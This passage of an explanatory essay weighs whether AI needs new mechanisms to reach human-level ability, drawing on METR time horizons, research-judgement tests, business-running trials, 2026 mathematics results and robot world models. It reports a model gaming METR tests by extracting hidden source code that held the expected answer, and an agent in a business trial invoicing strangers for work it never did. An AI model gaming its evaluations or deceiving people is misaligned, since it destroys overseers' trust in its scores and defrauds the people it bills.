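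Zhao found some evidence that longer tasks are riskier from the start by giving two open reasoning models the same problems at two lengths. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause. So p can fall as n rises, and the simple formula is then too optimistic about long tasks. (A harness that shows the model only what it needs for the current step might avoid some of this.)

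### METR's time horizons

METR times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs each model several times on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success against the time people took. The first four rows below are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
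| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | About 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week | — |

The last row comes from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats the figure from The Information, along with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that pace, horizons would reach a month of work by about spring 2027. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who expect AGI to take decades should reconsider once models complete multiweek software projects by themselves.

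The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. METR's January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results under different assumptions about human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would lengthen or shorten every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

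Cheating is another problem. In June, METR (2026) reported that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating attempts, and that Sol made these attempts more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR's time horizons are also based on unusually tidy tasks, which are self-contained, have clear instructions and are mostly scored automatically. The human times are for skilled people new to the project, who are slower than its regular staff. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

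OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, allows a comparison with untidy work because it includes data on the jobs the company's researchers give to agents. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs the models.

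Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such data with forecasts based on METR's chart. One forecast for September puts the 80% horizon at 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure inside OpenAI and 177 times the figure inside Google, which implies real-world horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the failures may be tasks nobody could have done.

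The OpenAI figures also suggest that length is only part of the problem. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, agents that succeed at 46% of three-hour tasks would succeed at 80% of tasks lasting about 50 minutes. The 80% horizon is instead 12 minutes, so agents often fail at short tasks too. The gap between 79% and 25% suggests that the kind of work also matters a lot.

### The price of training on long tasks

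Long tasks might also be expensive to learn. In a 2020 forecast, Ajeya Cotra estimated training computation as roughly

F × N × H,

where F is the computation for one second of the model's thinking, N is the number of training examples, and H is the effective horizon length, or how many seconds of thinking it takes to find out whether a change in behaviour helped. For predicting the next word, H is about a second. If feedback arrives after an hour, each example costs 3,600 times as much. If it arrives after a working year of 2,000 hours, each costs 7.2 million times as much. Training directly on year-long projects would then be out of reach for decades, even with no new mechanism missing.

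So far, training computation has grown less than Cotra's formula predicts. Between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, the 50% horizon grew almost 700-fold, while public estimates of training computation grew about 45-fold. Better algorithms could explain the difference, so this doesn't refute the formula. Cotra also allowed that skills learned from short examples might carry over to long tasks, and that seems to have happened to a large extent. Developers can also shorten H by scoring parts of a task, as the hidden judge in *EdgeBench* does, if someone can tell whether each part is good.

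### Why checks matter so much

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. A program that checks one answer a second can score a million attempts in 12 days on a single processor, while an expert who needs half an hour for each would take 250 working years. If the score is a company's profit after a year, each round of training takes a year. This is why the method has produced much larger gains in mathematics and code than in work such as choosing a research direction, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains.

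Human judges are also unreliable, but more comparisons can make up for random errors. If a judge picks the better of two answers with probability q, and the errors are random, training needs roughly 1/(2q − 1)² times as many comparisons as with a perfect judge. That is 3.4 times as many at q = 0.77 and 25 times as many at q = 0.6. Consistent errors are worse, because training rewards the model for exploiting them. A model that learns from judges who like confident prose will write confidently whether or not it is right. Automatic tests can have the same problem, as Sol's cheating illustrates, but developers can fix a faulty test more easily than they can change a person's taste.

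### Research judgement

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models judge research before anyone has done it. Experienced AI safety researchers compared pairs of research proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs on which they had strong preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal the researchers preferred 60% of the time, while another experienced researcher would do so an estimated 77% of the time. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Two scored near chance, and Astra scored below it.

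With only 92 pairs, chance alone can easily move a score by ten percentage points, so Fable 5 may have had little more skill than the newer models. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable used few tokens and couldn't search the web. Fable did score higher with more thinking, so the test may have understated its ability.

A deeper problem is that the answer key consists of opinions. Before discussion and filtering, the labels agreed with other researchers' choices only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Nobody has carried out the proposals to see which ones work, so a model could disagree with the experts and be right. The result is still striking, because the newer models are much better at mathematics and programming but no better at predicting the experts' choices.

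METR's November update includes tests of judgement with similar results. According to Newsroom America, METR staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. This gap can grow even while models improve at both, so it is consistent with AI being only a few years behind on open-ended tasks.

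### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence that AI merely lags on long tasks. Mazeika and colleagues built it from real freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture and game design. Many of the projects had taken a professional more than ten hours. People compare the agent's work with the professional's and judge whether a client would accept it as at least as good. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

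That is a sixteenfold rise in 13 months on work that no program can score. The remaining gap may also be smaller than it looks, because a score well below 100% could mean parity with professionals. If two equally good professionals did the same project, judges might rate the second one's work at least as good as the first's only somewhat more than half the time.

But a freelance project is easier to judge than much other work. The client has written a brief, anyone can look at the finished animation, and an agent can render its own draft and compare it with the brief. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including Fable 5.2, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

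### Fifteen businesses

Running a business offers even less feedback. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five real businesses, including a translation service and a seller of printed funeral programmes. Under the rules described in Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026), each business began on November 30 with $1,000, a bank account, a web browser and the ability to start other agents. The models could not contact strangers to sell to them, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to offer something customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

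All 15 lost money. Adding up the results that Andon Labs lists for each business gives these totals:

| Model | Sales | Total loss | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $1,013 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $1,282 | $256 |

The ranking by profit is almost useless, because a model that did nothing would have won. Astra came first, but it sold nothing and spent only $65 per business on advertising. Fable made 11 of the 12 sales and looks more like a trader. The trial also had no human entrants, and most new businesses run by people would probably lose money in their first three days.

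It does illustrate how little feedback such work provides. Suppose 1% of visitors buy from one version of a web page and 2% buy from another. A business would need about 2,300 visitors to each version to detect the difference reliably. With 12 sales spread over 15 businesses, the models had almost no evidence about which of their decisions were wrong, and a person in their place would have had no more.

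A shortage of feedback explains less of the results of a similar trial. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that seven models with $300 each earned nothing in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for $12,431 for work it hadn't done. Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the time, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row. Most people would recognise these as bad decisions before seeing any sales figures. The instruction to "make as much money as possible" may have encouraged the invoices, but it probably didn't encourage the sleeping.

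### Judging without a check

Critics can reply that judging work without a clear check is itself the missing ability. People also work without automatic tests, and good managers notice that a plan is failing long before the accounts show it. If models can't do this, saying that they fail because the tasks are hard to check only restates the problem.

The reply is strong because error correction depends on judgement when no program can check the work. If a model makes a mistake in 1% of steps, catching only 20% of its mistakes instead of 90% lowers its 50% point from 693 steps to 87. The same model could therefore handle long programming tasks, where tests expose its mistakes, and fail at much shorter business tasks. In Mineault and colleagues' experiment, the models failed to look for mistakes on the chess pages even though they had a suitable checking tool.

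The rise in the Remote Labor Index is the best evidence against a fixed barrier, since an agent presumably has to judge its own drafts to produce work that clients would accept. The TASTE scores suggest that judgement of research hasn't improved in the same way, but they come from one small test over a few months. To support the strong reading of the mechanism claim, the plateau would have to last much longer, despite better data and feedback.

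Judgement could also be a separate ability without requiring a new mechanism. People acquire good taste in research from supervisors' comments and from watching projects succeed or fail, and developers can collect both as training data. Some researchers have begun to use reinforcement learning to train models in scientific taste. If this works, the missing part was at most a new training signal, which would support only the weak reading. If models trained on tens of thousands of careful expert comparisons still scored near chance on new ones, the critics would have a much stronger case.

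The results of some decisions, such as which company to found, take years to appear, and even experienced people see only a handful of outcomes in a career. Their judgement may not be very good, so models might match it sooner than we would expect from the lack of feedback.

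## Producing new ideas

Many sceptics doubt that a neural network can think of a new research project. They argue that a network trained on human output can only recombine what people have already written. If they are right, and people can do more than that, invention needs a mechanism that current methods lack.

Whether models can only recombine what people have written depends largely on what "recombine" means. In a loose sense, human authors only recombine too, since every English novel rearranges the same 26 letters. The premise that models learn only from human writing is also weaker than it was in 2022, because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, which can include things no person wrote. The claim is worth testing only if its proponents specify which kinds of new idea models cannot produce.

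Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, distinguished three kinds in *The Creative Mind* (1990):

- Combination joins familiar ideas, as when physicists pictured the atom as a tiny solar system.
- Exploration finds something new within accepted rules. Chemists did this when they looked for the elements missing from Mendeleev's periodic table.
- Transformation changes the rules. Chemists had assumed that carbon atoms form open chains until August Kekulé proposed that those in benzene form a ring.

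The sceptics' claim is most plausible for transformation, but for several years models seemed to fail even at combination. In 2023 Dwarkesh Patel asked why models that had memorised so much human knowledge had not made one new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought a moderately intelligent person who knew as much would notice when two facts from different parts of medicine together implied a cure.

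The first results were unimpressive. Doocs recalls that in October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found the solutions in existing papers. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve did produce new mathematics. It improved slightly on the best known solutions to 23 of 67 problems and equalled them on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). But one of the mathematicians who ran it thought an expert could have matched any single result with a few months' work.

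### The mathematics of 2026

| Problem | Posed | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | Disproved in May by an OpenAI model |
| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | Disproved in July for three or more dimensions, with Claude Fable |
| Local smoothing conjecture | 1991 | Proved in October by OpenAI models |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | Proved in November by an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude |
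| VP ≠ VNP | 1979 | Proved in November by Anthropic and OpenAI models |

#### Unit distances

Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2n pairs, because each point has four nearest neighbours and each pair counts once. Choosing a longer distance that more pairs share, then shrinking the grid until that distance equals 1, gives more. A grid point has 8 neighbours at distance √5 (5 = 1² + 2²), 16 at √65 (65 = 5 × 13) and 32 at √1,105 (1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17). Each new prime factor that is one more than a multiple of 4 doubles the number of neighbours. But these primes keep getting larger, and the grid must grow to fit the longer distances, so the number of neighbours grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better.

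The OpenAI model kept the primes fixed and enlarged the number system instead. Grid points correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. In that system, 5 splits into the factors 2 + i and 2 − i, and the choice between them produces the doubling. In larger systems, a single prime can split into many such pairs, so the doubling can continue without larger primes. The points then form a lattice in many dimensions, and the last step of the proof projects them onto the plane.

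Larger systems also need more points, so the proof has to show that the number of neighbours per point grows fast enough relative to the number of points. Suppose, with made-up figures, that each enlargement multiplies the number of points by 1,000 and the number of neighbours per point by 1.1. Then n points have about n^0.014 neighbours each. Erdős had thought it impossible for the number of neighbours to grow as a fixed power of n.

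Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, trace most of the disproof's ingredients to earlier work. Number theorists had known since the 1960s how to build infinite towers of number systems that stay manageable as they grow. The new step was to let the systems grow without limit in a problem about the plane. Will Sawin, who co-wrote the paper, explains that people were unlikely to try this because the natural generalisation gives no sign that larger systems would help. It uses one larger system and more and more points, and it gives Erdős's old result whichever system one picks.

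People chose the problem, checked the proof and improved it. According to Computational Complexity (2026), the original paper has no human co-authors, though an OpenAI researcher ran the model and two others verified the result. Sawin then simplified the argument so that it needed only one prime. The simplified version gives an explicit gain in the exponent of about 6 × 10^−38, which Sawin later raised to 0.014 (OpenAI, 2026). *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026), which refutes another well-known conjecture, cites the disproof.

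In Boden's terms this is a combination of number theory and geometry, followed by a bold exploration. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Scientific American that the model hadn't invented anything fundamentally new. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, thinks the same experts would have found the counterexample if someone had brought them together and asked them to look for one. She may be right, but Noga Alon believes every mathematician in the field had thought about the problem. The model found what Patel had asked for, a connection between distant subjects that specialists had missed.

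#### A map that sends three points to one

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that turn three numbers into three others using polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point. If it is a nonzero constant, different points that are close enough together never land on the same spot, and the conjecture implied that the same is true of points any distance apart. Fable's map has a determinant of −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same place, which anyone can check with school algebra.

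Finding the map was much harder than checking it. The mathematician Terence Tao analyses the map in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. The determinant could have had terms of degree up to 18, so about 1,300 coefficients had to vanish at once, but a general polynomial of the map's degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao concludes that a brute-force search was very unlikely to find the map.

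The map has a geometric explanation. The polynomial (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) can be split into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, depending on which root goes into the linear factor. As long as that root stays apart from the other two, it remains clear which root is which after a small change to the polynomial. Multiplying the factors is therefore reversible locally but three-to-one overall. A suitable slice of the space of such pairs happens to be equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, and Tao has no completely satisfactory geometric reason for that.

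In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) report that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with work that led to the counterexample map. Mathematicians explained the map geometrically afterwards. The result is exploration because the map is an ordinary object that the accepted rules had always allowed.

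#### From counterexamples to proofs

Timothy Gowers, also one of the nine, at first misheard the news about unit distances and spent an evening believing that a model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that the model had instead disproved it. He reasoned that a computer might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, but that a proof seemed to require a major new idea.

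The relief lasted about five months, until OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture in October. The conjecture concerns how sharply waves can focus, and the result implies two other central conjectures of analysis in every dimension.

A proof of VP ≠ VNP followed in November. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant of a large table is quick to compute because its minus signs allow shortcuts. The new theorem shows that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only additions and multiplications. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that an internal Claude model found the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced the computer-checked version, while staff helped with the presentation. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that OpenAI's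 proof appeared about four hours later, shares some ideas with Anthropic's and differs at key steps. Tom Gur of Cambridge considers the advance far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before. That makes it the best candidate here for more than a combination of existing ideas, though a powerful new technique can still leave a field's basic concepts unchanged.

Nobody can yet say whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, contains a new concept or is an enormous exploration with known tools. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several checking programs. An attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages, according to Romero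 (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Experts did manage to understand an earlier AI proof of a weaker statement, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

### What produced the results

The companies have disclosed only part of how their systems work. OpenAI describes the model behind the unit distance result as a general-purpose reasoning model, with no special training in mathematics and no software to guide its search for proofs. Its chain of thought moved quickly through ideas from many areas, and most of it dealt with possible counterexamples. One line reads, "Number fields deserve a closer look." Scientific American reports that, for another proof, OpenAI released a prompt that told the model to divide the work among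 up to 64 agents.

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August an unreleased Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but raised the share of a certain function's zeros proven to obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) records the work of one agent, which another copy of Claude had told to develop one idea. Over three and a half hours and 53 tool calls, the agent found that the idea didn't work, then used the same mathematical object to reach a different result by a method its instructions hadn't suggested.

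Chains of thought, tools and teams of agents are all current methods. The two companies that proved VP ≠ VNP on the same day may have used an undisclosed component, but both would have needed one. If their internal models are transformers trained by gradient descent, as everything disclosed suggests, the strong reading of the mechanism claim is false for solving mathematical problems that someone has already posed.

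It is harder to say how much of this was insight and how much was persistence. Daniel Litt, another of the nine, observes that the best autonomous results have come from running models through whole lists of problems and keeping the ones they solve. A model with a 1% chance of solving each of 500 open problems would solve about five, and few people would hear about the other 495. People also contribute in ways that are hard to trace. Before OpenAI announced its September result on the equations of fluid flow, rumours spread among mathematicians about where the proof had come from. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

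Gowers suggests measuring the length, in bits, of the shortest set of hints from which experts could reconstruct a proof. This measure could separate insight from persistence. Someone without a hint of k bits can try all 2^k possibilities, so a million attempts can replace a hint of about 20 bits. Replacing a hundred bits would take about 10^30 attempts, which is too many to make. Gowers guesses that the unit distance proof needs only a short set of hints, including "look for a counterexample" and Sawin's suggestion to enlarge the number systems while keeping the primes small. If the proofs of late 2026 need much longer sets, the models must have learned which approaches to try.

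### Problems nobody has posed

People posed all five problems, most of them before any neural network had outperformed a human at any task. Choosing a question is different from answering one, and founding a theory is more different still. When Claude Shannon defined information in 1948, the definition was not on any list of open problems, and no program could have checked whether it was a good one. In May, Litt noted that many algebraic geometers work on long research programmes instead of single problems, and that AI had so far had little effect there. The near-chance scores on TASTE also suggest that models are poor at judging which research is worth doing.

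But the line between posing and solving is not sharp. A long proof needs hundreds of intermediate questions, and in Anthropic's transcript one copy of Claude set a question for another. In these cases, the models had a final goal that showed which intermediate questions were useful. A theory-builder has to work for years without one. Gowers nonetheless expects AI to soon become good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions.

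Research on AI itself gives mixed evidence. In August, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten faults, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This extends AI's record of new ideas from proofs to experiments, but as the title implies, people had already identified the faults and worked out how to measure them.

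Critics of PreTrainBench, in which agents train language models, ask whether the agents invent training recipes or reuse published ones. A good score doesn't show which they did, since a competent engineer would also start from the best published recipe. A recipe that improved the scaling exponent would be much stronger evidence of invention, because few of the changes people have made to language models have done so.

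Transformation is also an odd standard for human-level ability, because most scientists never change the rules of their field as Kekulé did, and nobody concludes that their brains lack a mechanism that his had. Models that explored as well as good scientists but never transformed anything would fall short of only a handful of people per generation.

### Tests that could settle it

The ARC Prize Foundation intends its next test, ARC-AGI-4, to measure what it calls the "invention gap". In ARC-AGI-3, designers gave every game a rule to find and a goal to reach. Case and Danger say the new test is about open-ended innovation, which suggests that players will have to produce something the designers didn't have in mind. That will be difficult to score, because if a program can recognise a good invention, developers can train models on its scores, and if only people can, the scores will depend on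 taste.

Another approach is to train a model only on text from before a discovery. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed ending the training data at 1911 and seeing whether the model arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Success would be strong evidence against the mechanism claim, provided that the data contained no later text and the prompt didn't hint at the theory.

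Failing a cutoff test would show much less than passing one. A group including researchers at the University of Zurich has built Ranke-4B, a family of models for historians, including one trained only on text up to 1913. Its training text came to 80 billion tokens, about 1/700 of what Chinchilla's ratio implies for a model trained with GPT-6 Astra's estimated computation. A model that small can't reliably do today's physics homework, so its failure to find relativity wouldn't be surprising. Open problems avoid this difficulty, because a full-sized model can attempt them and no text contains the answer. The unit distance problem was one of these, so the result was in effect a cutoff test with the cutoff set at the present.

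A later cutoff could also test how well a model chooses research questions. Developers could train a large model on text up to 2015, ask it which research directions in a field deserved ten years of work, and compare its choices with those of experts writing at the time. The later record would serve as the answer key, though an imperfect one because some good ideas never attract funding. Unlike the answer key for TASTE, it would be based on what happened rather than on opinions.

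## Perception and physical skill

AI models made all of these discoveries by working with symbols, which Yann LeCun regards as the easier part of intelligence. He compares machines with children and house cats instead. No robot can yet do everything in the physical world that a ten-year-old can.

### LeCun's argument

According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun made the case on stage in Paris in July. It is separate from his argument that errors build up over long answers, and it has four steps:

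1. People and animals learn most of what they know about the world through their senses.
2. Predicting the next symbol works because the list of symbols is finite. The method doesn't carry over to continuous, noisy input such as video.
3. A system that can't predict the physical world can't plan in it.
4. Human-level AI therefore needs a different design.

LeCun supports the first step with an estimate. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the two optic nerves have about a million fibres each. If each fibre carries one byte a second, the child has taken in

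16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 1 ≈ 1.15 × 10^14 bytes.

All the text on the internet is about 10^14 bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) gives an earlier version of the comparison between a child's visual input and text. It assumes ten bytes per optic nerve fibre and much less text, and estimates that the child has taken in 50 times as much data as the largest language models.

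The lower figure for the child is about right. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues recorded signals from guinea pig eyes and estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second. At that rate, two eyes would send 1.4 × 10^14 bytes in 16,000 hours. At four bytes per token, the 56 trillion tokens of text that Chinchilla's ratio implies for GPT-6 Astra come to about 2.2 × 10^14 bytes. The largest models may therefore have been trained on somewhat more data than a four-year-old has received through the eyes.

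Counting bytes is also a poor way to measure what a child learns. Much of what children see is the same few rooms, although LeCun replies that a network learning without labels needs this repetition. A harder objection comes from a reader of the essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, who replied that the comparison should include blind and deafblind people too. They take in far fewer bytes and still learn how objects behave. The first step of the argument may still hold, since touch is also a sense, but the volume of visual data can't be what matters most.

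For the second step, suppose a video shows a ball reaching a fork, where it goes left or right with equal probability. A network trained to predict each pixel with minimal squared error will output the brightness x that minimises ½(1 − x)² + ½x², which is x = ½. It therefore draws a half-bright smudge on both paths, which never happens in the real video. A language model predicting the same event assigns 50% to "left" and 50% to "right", then samples one.

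This objection applies to the simplest kind of pixel prediction, but modern video generators largely avoid the problem. Most use diffusion, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into one sharp outcome, so the ball can go either way depending on the noise. LeCun's objection still holds in that predicting pixels is wasteful. If a bottle falls and splashes, a generator has to draw every droplet, even though someone planning to catch the bottle doesn't need to know where each one lands.

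### Predicting descriptions instead of pixels

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network, the encoder, turns each part of a video into a list of numbers called features. A second network, the predictor, learns to predict the features of hidden parts from those of visible parts. The features don't have to record every detail, so the system can leave out those it can't predict.

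The encoder could give every picture the same features, which would make prediction perfectly accurate but useless. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes two standard ways to prevent this. Researchers either add a training penalty that keeps the features varied or take the prediction targets from a slowly changing copy of the encoder.

A robot can plan with such a system if the predictor also takes the robot's actions as input. To put a cup on a shelf, the robot gets a photograph of the cup on the shelf, and the encoder turns it into goal features. The software then looks for the series of actions that minimises

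|predicted features after the actions − goal features|,

where the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. It tries many random series, keeps those whose predicted outcomes are closest to the goal, generates variations on them and repeats. The robot carries out the first action, looks again and makes a new plan.

The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, learned from over a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of robot video. The model could then plan robot arm movements for tasks it hadn't been trained on. A million hours is more than 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, yet the child handles objects far better. So if the child's advantage comes from data, it must come from a different kind of data, such as the results of the child's own actions.

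### Whether world models are new in kind

Generative world models predict what a scene will look like. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 creates landscapes that a user can explore for a few minutes. Another DeepMind system, Dreamer 4, built a world model from recordings of people playing *Minecraft*, then learned to mine diamonds by practising inside that model. Danijar Hafner, who led the Dreamer 4 project, said in an article on the Chinese site Huxiu that it learns from pixels but predicts in an abstract space. The two approaches are therefore closer than LeCun's contrast suggests.

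Neither approach is clearly qualitatively new. Of the five criteria for a new mechanism, JEPA clearly meets only one, a new training signal, because its predictor learns to predict features instead of text or pixels. Researchers train it by gradient descent, usually with transformers, and the search method in Meta's newest version dates from 1997. Even if physical skill required JEPA, that would support only the weak reading of the mechanism claim.

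World-model researchers disagree about whether more scale would be enough. Hafner thinks the field has the core framework and now lacks only data, computing power and large-scale deployment. The cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum doubts that enlarging world models will reproduce human ones, which also include causes, hypothetical situations and other people's thoughts. Randall Balestriero, who has worked on JEPA with LeCun, thinks the biggest unknown is whether the abstract features are useful for planning.

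### What the newest systems can do

Work at LeCun's company, AMI Labs, can't yet settle whether perception and physical skill require new mechanisms. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) put the company's funding at $1.03 billion. LeCun reports that its video models detect impossible events on screen, but in September a vice-president described the company as in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

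The most informative JEPA results come from Meta, where Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (*RoboJEPA*, 2026) trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion weights on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. Their prediction error followed a scaling law, and a curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion weights accurately predicted the errors of the two larger ones. New skills also appeared in order with more computation. Models could reach for a point after about 10^20 operations, but none could push an object towards a target until about 10^22.

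Lower error didn't always make the robot perform better. When an obstacle blocked the direct path, small models often beat larger ones until the researchers changed the last stage of training, mainly by having models predict ten steps ahead instead of two. After that, performance rose with computing power on this task too.

The table gives success rates on a real robot arm. The two π models, from the company Physical Intelligence, turn pictures and written instructions directly into movements.

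| System | Goal | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion weights | Picture | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion weights | Picture | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |

The comparison isn't direct, because a picture of the goal gives different information from a sentence. π0.5 must be able to lift objects, since it moved them successfully in 53% of attempts. Zholus and colleagues suspect that it failed at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in its training data. RoboJEPA is also far too slow to catch a falling cup, since it needs several seconds and a group of graphics chips to make a plan.

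### Seeing as well as a child

Until recently, tests of early visual skills seemed to show a large gap between models and people in basic perception. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collected 388 questions that need little language or knowledge, such as ones that involve following one line through a tangle or counting stacked blocks when some are hidden. Adults averaged 94.1%, while the best model in January, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 49.7%. On a 20-question version, most models did worse than the average three-year-old, and Gemini was about 20 points behind six-year-olds.

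Chen and colleagues suggested that progress might require changes to the architecture or training, because larger models did only somewhat better. Scores have since risen quickly. Alibaba's Qwen team reported the figures for the two Qwen models, and Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported those for Kimi-K3 in *ResVision*.

| System | BabyVision score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 49.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9% |
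| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with a code tool | 85.6% |
| Kimi-K3, with resized images and close-ups | 80.8% |
| Adults | 94.1% |

The best of these scores closes about four-fifths of January's gap between Gemini and adults. Both Qwen models have 27 billion weights, and the newer one builds on an earlier generation's architecture, so better training probably explains most of its gain. Developers may have trained on similar puzzles. A program that measures pixels also solves the puzzles differently from a child, who solves them at a glance, and nobody has published children's scores on the full test.

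Part of the January gap arose because the tests did not elicit abilities the models already had. The image encoder that Zhan and colleagues examined turns each square of 32 by 32 pixels into one token and blurs fine detail. Enlarging images according to how much detail they contained raised BabyVision scores by 10 to 24 points in four models, without changing their weights. In another experiment, they put up to 20 small shapes in a strip covered by ten tokens. A simple classifier could always read the correct number of shapes from the tokens, so the information had reached the language model, but the model never answered correctly when there were more shapes than tokens.

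### Robots and cars

Robots do best at narrow tasks in places arranged for them. In November, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 and reported that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That is impressive for a humanoid, but a robot that couldn't correct its mistakes would complete a chore of ten such steps only 66% of the time.

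Results for the previous version, from July, show how uneven robots' hand skills are. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the robot succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. It succeeded 44% of the time at tying a rubbish bag and 32% of the time at using a dustpan. Screwing in a bulb is probably harder than unscrewing one because the robot has to line up the threads, which people do largely by touch.

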